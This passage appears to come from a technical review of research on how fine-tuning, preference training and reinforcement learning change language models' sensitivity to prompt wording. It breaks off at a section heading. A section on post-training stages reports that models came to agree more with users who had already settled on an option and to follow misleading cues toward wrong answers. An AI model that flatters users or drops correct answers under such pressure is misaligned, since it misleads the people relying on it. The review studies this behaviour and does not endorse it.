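Most tuning data consist of clean, grammatical instructions, but users make mistakes. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, tested whether training on flawed instructions would help models cope with them. They combined three instruction datasets, with about 123,000 examples, and damaged the instructions in six ways: deleting common words such as "the" and "of", shuffling words, deleting words at random, replacing words, inserting words and adding misspellings. Apart from the deletion of common words, each change affected about a quarter of the words in an instruction. They left the inputs and responses unchanged.

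They tuned four base models on versions of the data in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the instructions were damaged, so the number of tasks and the number of examples stayed constant. They damaged the test instructions in the same way, and all the tests in the table below included worked examples. Each cell shows accuracy with clean test instructions, followed by accuracy with all of them damaged.

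| Model and test | Base model | Tuned on clean instructions | Tuned with half damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBH | 66.7 → 54.9 | 66.8 → 50.6 | 67.0 → 54.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, BBH | 82.7 → 68.1 | 83.8 → 70.8 | 83.3 → 70.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BBH | 78.3 → 68.1 | 81.8 → 70.1 | 81.2 → 70.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MMLU | 75.8 → 68.5 | 78.1 → 71.4 | 78.0 → 71.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, GSM8K | 88.8 → 53.0 | 90.0 → 55.0 | 89.9 → 55.5 |

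The clearest benefit was for Qwen2.5-7B on BBH. The base model lost 11.8 points, the model tuned on clean instructions lost 16.2, and the model tuned with half of the instructions damaged lost 12.2. One would expect this if tuning on clean instructions had made the model depend on well-formed instructions. Llama-3.1-70B showed a much weaker version of the same pattern on BBH, with losses of 10.2, 11.7 and 10.6 points in the same order. In the other three rows, tuning on clean instructions reduced the loss. For the larger models, the benefit was usually less than a point. The best result for Llama-3.1-70B on MMLU came from damaging all the training instructions, which raised its accuracy on damaged test instructions from 71.4% to 72.8%.

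(The table leaves out tests in which only some of the instructions were damaged, because those on GSM8K look wrong. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 12.5% with a quarter of the instructions damaged but 42.7% with all of them damaged. This could happen if the scoring counted nearly every question with a clean instruction as wrong.)

These results are about how well models tolerate damaged instructions, which is different from how much their outputs vary across equivalent prompts. Misspelled instructions usually keep their meaning, but many instructions damaged in other ways don't. One BBH question asks which sentence has the correct adjective order. Random deletions reduced it to "Which has the correct adjective", and Llama-3.1-70B got it wrong even after training on damaged instructions, though a person might have too. Alajrami and colleagues also mixed all six kinds of damage in the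 main tests, so the results don't show whether the models became better at handling typos in particular.

Training on badly damaged instructions did surprisingly little harm. When Alajrami and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B on one dataset with the words of every instruction shuffled, it scored 62.3% on BBH with clean instructions, compared with 60.9% after normal tuning. Presumably most of the tasks were still clear from the shuffled words and the input.

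### Steady because the instruction is ignored

If a model can work out the task without a proper instruction, it may learn to mostly ignore the instruction. It would then answer paraphrases very consistently, but also miss changes to the instruction that matter.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found this failure in models fine-tuned to play two games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the card game General Points. When every training prompt contained the same instructions, the models kept using the vocabulary from training even when a test prompt changed it. Varying the instructions during training greatly improved performance on new versions. In the card game, for example, the face cards' values varied across training prompts, so the model could get a king's value only from the prompt.

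The right answer to these prompts depends on the rules, so the prompts are not equivalent. The extra variety therefore taught the models when to change their answers, whereas paraphrases in tuning data teach them to keep the same answer when only the wording changes. A test that uses only paraphrases can't show whether a model has understood all the wordings or ignored them. Adding a few prompts with a different meaning, as Sun and colleagues did with "not", would help to distinguish these two cases.

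The effect of tuning on a single phrasing is also harder to predict because models may ignore instructions. A model should become less consistent on every other wording if only familiarity matters, but more consistent if it learns to ignore the instruction. Choi tests this by training each model on one instruction, with no paraphrases or special objective, and comparing its robustness to unseen paraphrases before and after.

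## Do the loss function and preference training matter?

Both probably matter, but the evidence is better for the loss function. In a large set of training runs from 2025, models had lower measured sensitivity to equivalent prompts when the loss gave less weight to the response, though this may only mean that their outputs were less certain. Preference training and reinforcement learning can also change how wording affects a model's outputs, but nobody seems to have measured sensitivity to equivalent prompts in a single model after each stage of its training.

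### Weighting the prompt and the response

The usual instruction-tuning loss counts only the response tokens. In their 2025 study of the loss function, Chatterjee and colleagues instead gave the prompt and the response separate weights, $\lambda_p$ and $\lambda_r$, each between 0 and 1. If $\ell(q_i)$ is the total log-probability of prompt $q_i$, and $\ell(r_i \mid q_i)$ is that of its response, the weighted loss is

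$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{weighted}} = -\frac{\sum_i \big[\lambda_p\,\ell(q_i) + \lambda_r\,\ell(r_i \mid q_i)\big]}{\sum_i \big(\mathbb{1}[\lambda_p \neq 0]\,|q_i| + \mathbb{1}[\lambda_r \neq 0]\,|r_i|\big)}.$$

The denominator counts only tokens with nonzero weight. A weight of 0 for the prompt and 1 for the response gives the usual instruction-tuning loss, while a weight of 1 for both treats the pair as ordinary pretraining text.

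For example, if a prompt has 20 tokens and its response has 80, each response token counts for 1/80, or 0.0125, under the usual loss. With a prompt weight of 0.2 and a response weight of 0.6, each response token counts for 0.006 and each prompt token for 0.002.

Chatterjee and colleagues tried six values for each weight, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Leaving out the case where both are zero, that makes 35 settings. They used every setting to train five base models, with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, on three datasets:

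- LIMA, about 1,000 carefully chosen examples from sources such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow;
- Alpaca-Cleaned, 52,000 machine-written examples;
- a sample of 150,000 examples from Tülu-v2, a mixture that includes FLAN data and conversations.

This made 525 runs, all without preference training. The team then calculated POSIX for each model on variants of 5,000 open-ended requests. The usual loss gave the lowest sensitivity in only one of the 15 model-dataset pairs. It often made the model more sensitive than its base model. Lower response weights consistently reduced sensitivity.

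The usual loss winning only one of the 15 pairs is weak evidence against it, because if all 35 settings were equally good, each would win an average of only 0.4 pairs by chance. The trend across response weights is better evidence because it doesn't depend on which single setting came first.

The least sensitive model isn't necessarily the best to use. With a response weight of zero, a model learns only to predict prompts. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore recommend a moderate response weight, which also did well on their five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. On average, the best setting for each pair scored 6.55% higher than the usual loss. Since they picked the best of 35 settings using the same benchmark scores, some of that gain is probably luck.

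### Better understanding or less certainty?

Chatterjee and colleagues suggest two reasons why the usual loss might make a model sensitive to prompt wording. The first is that putting all the weight on responses encourages the model to memorise common response patterns. The second is that leaving the prompt out of the loss makes the model worse at modelling prompts, and so perhaps worse at understanding them.

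For the second reason, they compared probabilities before and after tuning on examples from Tülu-v2. The usual loss barely changed the probability of the correct responses, except in Mistral-7B, but it made the prompts less probable. With the loss weights that gave the best benchmark performance, prompts became more probable in the Llama and Gemma models.

However, a model can understand a request without being good at predicting that someone would make it. Mistral's best weights in this comparison also gave the prompt zero weight. The weighted loss is then the usual loss multiplied by a constant. This mainly changes the size of the training steps, and optimisers such as Adam cancel most of that change. Yet Mistral's best average score on Tülu-v2 was 1.6% higher than with the usual loss, so some of the differences between settings may have little to do with the balance between prompt and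 response.

A simpler explanation for the lower sensitivity is that a low response weight leaves the model closer to its base model, with a flatter output distribution. POSIX tends to be lower when this distribution is flatter. A model that gave every token the same probability after every prompt would have a POSIX of zero, but it would be useless. Sharpening the distribution can raise POSIX, so lower response weights could reduce it by keeping the distribution flatter, without making the model any better at recognising paraphrases.

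The benchmark scores count somewhat against this explanation, since a barely trained model shouldn't be good at following instructions. But a model could learn the tasks well and still spread its probability over more wordings. Measuring how often each model's most likely response changed would help, as would applying Qin and colleagues' IPS measure, which isn't affected by uniform sharpening. Chatterjee and colleagues reported only POSIX.

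Another complication is that the test requests come from Alpaca-Cleaned, one of the three training sets. Tülu-v2 also overlaps with them, because it includes GPT-4 Alpaca, which reuses Alpaca's requests with new responses. A model might give a memorised response a high probability after the original wording but a much lower one after a loose paraphrase, which would raise POSIX. A lower response weight would probably weaken this effect. But the overlap can't fully explain the increased sensitivity, because Llama-3-8B also became more sensitive after training on LIMA, which doesn't draw on Alpaca.

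### Instruction tuning without preference training

In their earlier POSIX study, Chatterjee and colleagues tuned two base models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, on FLAN alone. The table compares these FLAN-only models with the base and released versions, using POSIX without worked examples (lower is less sensitive).

| Test | Llama-2 base | Llama-2 FLAN-only | Llama-2 chat | Mistral base | Mistral FLAN-only | Mistral instruct |
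|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, spelling | 0.083 | 0.113 | 0.082 | 0.065 | 0.140 | 0.105 |
| MMLU, templates | 1.120 | 0.229 | 0.809 | 1.222 | 0.668 | 1.464 |
| MMLU, paraphrases | 0.160 | 0.163 | 0.135 | 0.108 | 0.187 | 0.126 |
| Alpaca, spelling | 0.146 | 0.317 | 0.246 | 0.180 | 0.284 | 0.195 |
| Alpaca, templates | 0.202 | 0.166 | 0.164 | 0.217 | 0.163 | 0.124 |
| Alpaca, paraphrases | 0.252 | 0.267 | 0.660 | 0.242 | 0.278 | 0.296 |

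The released versions were less sensitive than the FLAN-only ones in eight of the twelve comparisons. The paper's summary mentions only one exception, template changes on MMLU, where the FLAN-only models were much less sensitive. But the FLAN-only models were also less sensitive to paraphrases of open-ended requests, narrowly for Mistral and by a wide margin for Llama-2.

The chat model's sensitivity to these paraphrases may not be due to preference training, because the two versions of Llama-2 also had different instruction data. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that the FLAN-only models handled MMLU templates so well because FLAN has many multiple-choice questions in varied templates. Chat models usually train on longer, more conversational responses, which could make them behave differently on open-ended requests even before preference training. To isolate the effect of preference training,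 one would have to compare a model just before and just after that stage.

The comparison between the FLAN-only models and their base models is easier to interpret because they differ only by one known round of instruction tuning. The FLAN-only models were less sensitive in all four tests with template changes and more sensitive in all eight with spelling errors or paraphrases. A few of the differences are tiny, such as 0.160 against 0.163, but the pattern suggests that tuning on many templates can reduce a model's sensitivity to layout without reducing its sensitivity to wording.

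In the 2025 study, Chatterjee and colleagues trained all 525 instruction-tuned models further with DPO, on about 60,000 pairs of chosen and rejected responses. Models tuned with the best weights still did better on benchmarks after DPO. Comparing each model's POSIX before and after DPO could have isolated the effect of preference training, but the study didn't report POSIX for any model after that stage.

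### Following one model through its training

Some developers publish a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after every stage of training. Ai2, for example, does this for its Tülu 3 and OLMo models, which go through supervised tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward depends on an automatic check of the answer. Researchers can use these checkpoints to compare training stages within one model, which Choi points out most studies of prompt sensitivity don't do. So far, they have mainly used them to study prompts that are similar but not strictly equivalent.

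*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested how models respond when asked to confirm personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. It compared prompts that differed by one word, such as "Luna is the better choice, right?" and the same sentence ending in "maybe?". It tested both options for each decision so that a model's bias toward one of them would cancel out.

None of the base checkpoints clearly agreed more with one ending than the other. By the final stage, the models agreed more with "maybe?", by 13 points in OLMo 3.1 32B, 10 points in OLMo 3 7B and 22 points in Tülu 3 8B. Recent commercial models behave similarly. The gap was in the same direction in 103 of the 106 models that Parikh tested, including Claude Fable 5, and averaged 27 points.

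Post-training clearly made these models more responsive to a small change in wording, but that isn't necessarily a fault. A reader could take a sentence ending in "maybe?" to mean that Luna might be the better choice, which is easier to agree with than that Luna is the better choice. The base models may have varied less because they didn't distinguish the two meanings.

DPO had a large effect in another of Parikh's tests. When users said they had already settled on an option, the base version of OLMo 3.1 32B agreed 19 points more often than when the question was neutral. That gap grew to 42 points over post-training, and the sharpest rise came at the DPO stage.

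Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, compared models after DPO with the same models after the final reinforcement-learning stage. They added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a user saying "I think the answer is B" when B was wrong, and measured how much the cue raised the probability of B. The effect of the cues grew in 12 of 13 comparisons across Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models, and 11 of the increases were statistically significant. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3. The final stage had changed its weights 45 times less than it changed those of the 8-billion-parameter version.

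Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between the DPO and reinforcement-learning versions. For cues that suggested an answer, this moved each version 61% to 73% of the way to the other's susceptibility. So in these models, reinforcement learning seems to have made the cues more influential partly by changing which tokens those layers attend to.

This doesn't mean that reinforcement learning always makes a model easier to mislead. Meta's instruct model and Tülu 3 share the Llama-3.1-8B base, but cues raised the probability of the wrong answer by about 15 percentage points less in Meta's model. A cue also adds information that a model might reasonably consider, whereas a paraphrase shouldn't add any.

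### Paraphrased maths problems

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) come closest to a stage-by-stage test with paraphrases in *Beyond Compression*. They wrote three paraphrases of each of 100 problems from American mathematics competitions and gave every model 16 attempts at each paraphrase. They counted a problem as solved under a paraphrase if at least one attempt succeeded. "Fragility" is the share of problems solved under at least one paraphrase that were solved under some but not all three.

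| Model | Stage | Solved under all three | Solved under at least one | Fragility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Base | 26% | 53% | 51% |
| Qwen3-4B | Supervised | 58% | 75% | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B | Released | 84% | 89% | 6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Base | 33% | 55% | 40% |
| Qwen3-8B | Supervised | 65% | 81% | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B | Released | 87% | 90% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Base | 5% | 22% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Supervised | 21% | 46% | 54% |
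| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Released (reinforcement learning) | 20% | 45% | 56% |

Fragility fell sharply after supervised training in all three models. It fell further in the released Qwen3 models, but not in the DeepSeek model trained with reinforcement learning.

Much of the improvement could come from the models getting better at maths. Suppose wording makes no difference and a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. In 16 attempts, it would solve any one paraphrase 56% of the time, so it would solve all three 18% of the time and at least one 91% of the time. Its expected fragility would be 81%. With a 20% chance per attempt, the expected fragility would be only 8%. Lower fragility is good for users, but it doesn't show that the model has become less sensitive to wording.

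Li and colleagues trained the supervised models themselves, while the released models came from Qwen's and DeepSeek's own supervised stages, so the stages compared don't form a single line of training. In their last stage, these two Qwen3 models learned to match a larger model's probabilities on text they had generated themselves, which is not reinforcement learning. The DeepSeek result is the only evidence here on reinforcement learning, and it compares two models with different supervised training.

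### The prompt format can reverse the result

Even when checkpoints come from one pipeline, the prompt format can change which one scores higher. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) tested Tülu models on revising text to meet exact constraints. On one task, the RLVR version beat the DPO version by 3.1 points with a shared plain-text format, but the DPO version won by 15.8 points when each model used its own chat format.

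Gupta and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared base models with aligned ones. In chat format, the aligned version seemed more likely to abandon a right answer for a cued wrong one in four of the six families they tested. In plain text, that increase disappeared or reversed in three of the four. Most base models could hardly answer in chat format, so they had few right answers to abandon. After fine-tuning on only about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing cues, the Llama-3.1-8B base model followed cues in chat format about as often as the full supervised model.

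A study that measures sensitivity to paraphrasing after each training stage could easily have the same problem. If the base model fails on every paraphrase in chat format, it will appear insensitive to wording, and the first stage of tuning will seem to make it sensitive.

### Why the training recipe may matter more than the stage

The effect of preference training varies by model. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how features of a supplied text, such as how many words it shares with the question, affect whether a model uses it. Supervised tuning created the same sensitivities in all four models tested. DPO largely removed them in Llama-3.2-1B but strengthened some in Llama-3.1-8B. The direction of DPO's effect broadly depended on whether the chosen and rejected responses in its training data differed in the same features. RLVR mostly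 left that direction unchanged.

By analogy, preference data might make a model more consistent across paraphrases if the chosen and rejected responses don't differ in ways that correlate with particular prompt wordings. But DPO doesn't reliably remove behaviours learned in the supervised stage. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traces behaviours that Tülu 3 learned from quirks in its supervised data. Some grew stronger in later stages and others weaker, with no clear pattern, but they generally didn't disappear.

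Recipes also differ in how much they narrow a model's outputs, which could affect POSIX. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a supervised model had an average of 2.35 effective options per token. DPO reduced this to 2.17 and PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, to 2.19. For Tülu 3, the narrowing depends on whether it is measured on the first token or on whole responses. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that the model became more certain of its first token at every stage. But in *The Alignment Tax*, the average number of groups of similar responses per question was 9.46 for the base model, 9.02 after supervised tuning and 9.31 at the end.

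### Reinforcement learning and reasoning models

The most direct evidence that reinforcement learning can increase prompt sensitivity comes from small, older models. *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (2024) covers three models with at most 1.3 billion parameters, trained to act in text-based games. The models overfitted to the prompt format used in training and became more sensitive to changes in it. Because this training was limited to games, the result may not apply to the final training stage of a general assistant, which uses many kinds of prompt.

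Developers can also apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without instruction tuning first, and the template then affects how well the model performs at the start of training. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 base models did about 60% better on maths problems with no template than with one. An unsuitable template can damage a model's reasoning, which reinforcement learning must then rebuild. Part of the apparent gain from training may therefore be recovery from a bad template, and a test with only that template couldn't show whether the model had become more consistent across templates.

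There is little evidence on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. *ReasonIF* (2025) includes a small check of whether rewording the prompt changes how well three such models follow instructions about the format of their reasoning. It made little difference, but the check used only two wordings and compared only average scores.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compares Qwen3-0.6B with its thinking mode on and off, using paraphrased questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. It sorts the answers into three categories. Without thinking, paraphrasing changed the share of answers in two of the categories by about 8 percentage points each. With thinking, no category changed by more than 0.7 points. These are net changes, so answers that moved in opposite directions would cancel out. Since the weights are the same in both modes, the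 difference comes from reasoning before answering, not from an extra stage of training.

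## What does fine-tuning on a single task do?

Fine-tuning on one task with one fixed instruction can make a model much less sensitive to how that instruction is worded, especially if the model is small. In larger models, the effect seems to depend on the model and the training instruction. Fine-tuning can also make a model rely on its training prompt, so that it does worse with other prompts. Most of the evidence comes from models that were already instruction-tuned, so it doesn't show what fine-tuning on a single task would do to a base model.

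### Why the effect could go either way

When every training example has the same instruction, $T$, a model can lower its loss in two ways. It can learn to do the task whenever it sees this kind of input, whatever the instruction, in which case rewording the instruction should matter less. Or it can learn to do the task only after $T$, which would leave it no better at the task when given other instructions. The training loss could be equally low in both cases.

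Suppose a model scores 60% and 70% under two instructions that are not used in fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, a model of the first kind might score 80% under both, which closes the 10-point gap. A model of the second kind might improve from 70% to 80% under the instruction that resembles $T$ but stay at 60% under the other, which widens the gap to 20 points.

### A before-and-after test on passage ranking

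Choi ran the most direct test of these two possibilities by training Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion, 4 billion and 8 billion parameters to judge whether a passage was relevant to a search query. The training data paired each of 5,000 queries with one relevant passage and one that a keyword search had returned but nobody had marked as relevant.

Each training run used one of two instructions, either a short one to judge whether the passage answered the query or a detailed one that added a strict definition of relevance. The training pairs and labels were the same for both. Choi trained three copies of each model with each instruction, changing only the random seed, and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

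In the test, the models reordered the top 100 passages from a keyword search for each query. They did this under ten paraphrased instructions, none of them identical to a training instruction. The score for passage $p$ and query $q$ was

$$s(q,p) = \ln P(\text{Relevant} \mid q, p) - \ln P(\text{Irrelevant} \mid q, p).$$

This is a form of forced choice, so formatting failures can't affect it. It also doesn't detect sensitivity to a paraphrase that raises every passage's score equally, because the model becomes more likely to say "Relevant" but the order of the passages stays the same.

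Choi measured the quality of each ranking with nDCG@10, a standard measure for search engines that looks at the top ten results. If $g_i$ is the relevance grade of the passage in position $i$, then

$$\text{nDCG@10} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)},$$

where $Z$ is the value of the sum for the best possible ranking. (Some versions use $2^{g_i}-1$ in place of $g_i$.) A perfect ranking scores 1. If a query has only one relevant passage and the model puts it third, the score is 0.5, because $\log_2 4 = 2$.

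The table shows the results across the ten paraphrases. Sensitivity is the standard deviation of nDCG@10, and the figures after fine-tuning are averages over the three seeds.

| Model | Training instruction | Mean nDCG@10 | Worst paraphrase | Best paraphrase | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None (before) | 0.375 | 0.200 | 0.475 | 0.0905 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Short | 0.524 | 0.480 | 0.555 | 0.0265 |
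| Qwen3-1.7B | Detailed | 0.502 | 0.455 | 0.547 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3-4B | None (before) | 0.638 | 0.568 | 0.691 | 0.0332 |
| Qwen3-4B | Short | 0.724 | 0.699 | 0.741 | 0.0143 |
| Qwen3-4B | Detailed | 0.710 | 0.685 | 0.728 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3-8B | None (before) | 0.710 | 0.689 | 0.727 | 0.0126 |
| Qwen3-8B | Short | 0.741 | 0.727 | 0.751 | 0.0086 |
| Qwen3-8B | Detailed | 0.729 | 0.690 | 0.746 | 0.0189 |

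In the two smaller models, sensitivity fell by 54% to 71%, and all four reductions were statistically reliable. Most of the change came from instructions that had worked badly. With the short training instruction, the smallest model gained 0.28 on what had been its worst paraphrase but only 0.07 on what had been its best. This fits the idea that the model learns during fine-tuning what counts as relevant, so it no longer needs the prompt to explain it well.

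After fine-tuning, the 4B model also roughly matched the original 8B model on both average score and sensitivity. But the smaller 1.7B model was still at least twice as sensitive after fine-tuning as the 8B model was before it.

Since the starting models were already instruction-tuned, the large drop at 1.7B is a drop from whatever sensitivity remained after that stage.

### A reliable difference between two unreliable changes

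At 8B, sensitivity fell by 0.0039 with the short training instruction (95% interval −0.0151 to 0.0032) and rose by 0.0063 with the detailed one (−0.0073 to 0.0166). Neither change was reliable, since both intervals include zero. But the difference between the two changes was 0.0103, and its interval (0.0021 to 0.0173) excludes zero.

These results are compatible because both changes start from the same measurement. If $S_0$ is the sensitivity before fine-tuning, and $S_{\text{short}}$ and $S_{\text{detailed}}$ are the sensitivities afterwards, then

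$$(S_{\text{detailed}} - S_0) - (S_{\text{short}} - S_0) = S_{\text{detailed}} - S_{\text{short}}.$$

Any error in $S_0$ affects both changes equally and cancels out of the difference. The two fine-tuned models also ranked passages for the same queries, so an unusual set of queries would tend to push their sensitivities in the same direction. Choi estimated the intervals by resampling the queries 10,000 times, using the same resampled queries for every version of the model. The interval for the difference between the two changes was about 0.015 wide, compared with about 0.030 if their errors had been independent.

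The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the two training instructions produced models with different sensitivities, but not that either model was more or less sensitive than the model it was trained from.

The difference was positive for all three seeds (0.0116, 0.0064 and 0.0128). A third training instruction, of intermediate length, also left the 8B model more sensitive than the short one did, by 0.0106. Both comparisons involve the short instruction, so that instruction may be unusual. The three training instructions differ in both length and strictness, so the experiment can't show which matters.

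The intervals also don't account for how the results would change with ten other paraphrases, and one paraphrase has a large influence. It is very short, consisting of the question "Does the passage answer the query?" and the two labels. When the 8B model was trained on the detailed instruction, its score under this paraphrase fell from 0.702 to 0.690, while its scores rose under eight of the other nine. Without this paraphrase, the standard deviation of the seed-averaged scores is about 0.013 both before and after training on the detailed instruction, so the apparent increase disappears. After training on the short instruction, the standard deviation is about 0.007, which is still lower than with the detailed instruction, but by about 0.006 instead of 0.010.

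One possible explanation is that a model trained on a long definition does worse when the prompt barely describes the task. That would be mild overfitting, but a single paraphrase is not enough evidence to establish it.

### Gemma and Mistral

Choi repeated the experiment with Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. In Gemma, sensitivity fell from 0.0086 to 0.0059 with the short training instruction and to 0.0083 with the detailed one. The difference between the two instructions was in the same direction as in Qwen3-8B for all three seeds, but it was only 0.0024, and its interval included zero.

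Mistral's sensitivity fell from 0.0174 to 0.0165 after training with the short instruction and to 0.0155 with the detailed one. The difference between the two training instructions was close to zero and in the opposite direction.

The Mistral result makes it harder to explain the pattern by model size or room for improvement. Mistral started out more sensitive than Qwen3-8B, so it had more room to improve, yet fine-tuning lowered its sensitivity by only 5% to 11%. Choi used the same training settings for every model, and those settings may have suited Mistral less well.

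### One template for random numbers

Training on a very different task from ranking gave similar results. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 released models to produce random numbers. Every training prompt used the same template and asked for exactly one number from a named distribution with given parameters. One training method taught the models the exact probability of each possible next token, and the other was ordinary supervised training on numbers drawn from the distribution.

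The researchers then tested the models on 18 prompts whose distributions were not used in training. They wrote each prompt in four ways: the training template, the same template with the parameters in JSON, the template after an irrelevant sentence about the weather, and a polite question. They measured error as the KL divergence between the correct next-token probabilities and the model's. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest errors across the four versions.

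| Model | Before | After, exact probabilities | After, sampled numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.758 | 0.087 | 0.567 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.533 | 0.032 | 0.020 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.516 | 0.201 | 0.097 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.781 | 0.142 | 0.202 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.326 | 0.017 | 0.013 |

The gap narrowed in all 12 models with both methods. Every fine-tuned model also did better on its worst version of the prompt than the original model did on its best, so the models had learned more than one template.

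Baldelli and colleagues point out that part of the narrowing is automatic, because the errors themselves became much smaller. As a share of each model's average error, the gap fell with both training methods in eight models, but it rose with both in two and with only one in the other two. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, the gap was 5% of the average error before training, 37% after training on exact probabilities, and 19% after training on sampled numbers.

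The rewordings were also fairly mild, since three of the four versions kept the template's instruction intact. The models could not have learned to ignore the prompt altogether, because only the prompt gave the distribution.

### Agents that depend on their training prompt

*Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* gives the clearest example of overfitting to one prompt. In one of its games, an agent has to tidy a house by choosing from a list of actions. Each prompt gives the goal, the possible actions, a description of the room and what the agent is carrying. The researchers trained agents on one prompt format, then tested them on three others with the same information. One reordered the parts, one put tags around each part, and one presented them as continuous prose.

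Before training, two small Flan-T5 models succeeded at most 45% of the time. After training, they succeeded more than 90% of the time with the training format, but their success rate was over 30 points lower with the prose format. The larger model had been fairly consistent across formats before training, so training seems to have created that model's gap.

The researchers also trained two larger models on the same game. Their success rates were as follows:

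| Model | Training format | New order | Tags | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 90% | 72% | 75% | 79% |
| Flan-T5 2.7B | 93% | 89% | 84% | 74% |

A game may exaggerate the effect of a small change in behaviour, because an agent has to choose well several times in a row. If success took ten correct actions, an agent with a 99% chance of getting each one right would succeed about 90% of the time, while an agent with a 97% chance would succeed about 74% of the time. In one example, an agent using the tagged format went back and forth between two actions four times before moving on.

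Training on one format also barely increased the similarity between the model's hidden states for different formats. In the smallest model, the hidden states for the same situation in two different formats had an average cosine similarity of 0.376 before training and 0.382 afterwards. Different situations in the same format had a similarity of 0.99, partly because such prompts share most of their text.

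These results are compatible with Choi's because the study of agents compares the training prompt with unfamiliar ones, while Choi's ranking test compares unfamiliar prompts only with each other. A model can become steadier across unfamiliar prompts and still do best with the one it trained on. Llama 7B, for example, lost between 11 and 18 points when the prompt format differed from the one it trained on, but its results with the other three formats were within 7 points of each other. In Choi's separate test on product searches, accuracy was also highest with the training instruction.

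The studies differ in other ways that could matter. The agents were trained with reinforcement learning, and most of their prompt variations changed the layout or order of a long prompt, whereas Choi reworded a short instruction. An agent trained on one layout may learn where to look for the list of actions, and that knowledge would be useless in another layout.

An overfitted model can still perform better than it did before training. After a drop of 30 points, a Flan-T5 agent would still succeed about 60% of the time, compared with at most 45% before training. A developer who controls the prompt can avoid the drop by keeping the training format. The drop matters more if users write their own prompts or if someone later edits the prompt without retesting the model.

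### When the trained task overrides the instruction

In *VWEN*, Nguyen (2026) tested fine-tuning on one task and on multiple tasks, using a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters to paraphrase Vietnamese. Nguyen trained several versions only on paraphrasing, with instructions to change a sentence either a little or a lot. The main version, also called VWEN, was trained on five related tasks as well, such as simplifying a sentence and judging whether two sentences mean the same.

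Nguyen ran every test input with a standard instruction and with a phrasing that never appeared in training. For light paraphrasing, success meant changing the sentence by the requested amount while keeping its meaning. On this measure, one paraphrase-only version scored 0.66 with both phrasings. VWEN's score fell from 0.73 to 0.67, and the largest fall was from 0.76 to 0.68. (The paper's text puts the maximum cost of the new phrasing at 0.06, but the figures in its results show 0.08.)

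Some of this loss may not come from overfitting, because the two phrasings could differ in how well they work. The starting model had not received this fine-tuning with either phrasing, yet switching phrasings lowered its score from 0.90 to 0.87 on light paraphrasing and from 0.75 to 0.66 on judging whether sentences mean the same, and raised it from 0.08 to 0.17 on heavy paraphrasing. The fine-tuned models' losses on light paraphrasing were no larger than the biggest of these changes.

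Nguyen concludes that the models respond to the meaning of the instruction and have not memorised a template, but another of Nguyen's results suggests that this is only partly true. When asked whether two sentences meant the same thing, the paraphrase-only versions usually rewrote the text instead of answering yes or no. Between 71% and 74% of their outputs were invalid, compared with none from the starting model or VWEN.

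The paraphrase-only versions did follow the instruction about how much to change a sentence. They seem to have kept responding to the part of the instruction that varied in training, while often ignoring the part that stayed the same, which was the request to paraphrase. A test that only rewords the trained task would miss this failure. The failure may not matter in a tool used only for paraphrasing, but it would be serious in a general assistant.

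### The training prompt affects other tasks

A developer who checks only the trained task may not notice any effect of the training prompt. In *Training Prompt Matters*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained released Llama-2 and Qwen3 models on one task and then on a second. For the second task, they trained 21 copies, each with a different version of the same instruction. They tested each copy on both tasks and on a third it had never trained on.

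The 21 copies did about equally well on the second task but very differently on the other two. In one experiment with Llama-2-7B-chat, the second task was to summarise Amazon product reviews. Two of the training instructions differed only slightly in wording, but compared with training on the original instruction, one lowered the score on the first task by 65% and the other raised it by 91%. Percentage changes like these can look large when the original score is low.

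The equal scores on the second task don't show that the models had become robust, because the researchers tested each copy only with its own training prompt. A copy that had completely overfitted to that prompt could have done just as well.

Training prompts that helped on one of the other tasks tended to help on the rest. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the differences between prompts aren't random, though a lucky training run could also preserve several abilities. They also measured the loss under each instruction before training, and instructions with a lower loss tended to produce better results on other tasks afterwards. This second finding is harder to attribute to luck, and it makes sense if a prompt the model already handles well requires less change to the weights.

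The same idea might explain why Choi's training instructions had different effects at 8B parameters. Choi did not report the models' initial loss under each instruction, but it would be easy to calculate.

### Base, instruction-tuned and task fine-tuned versions together

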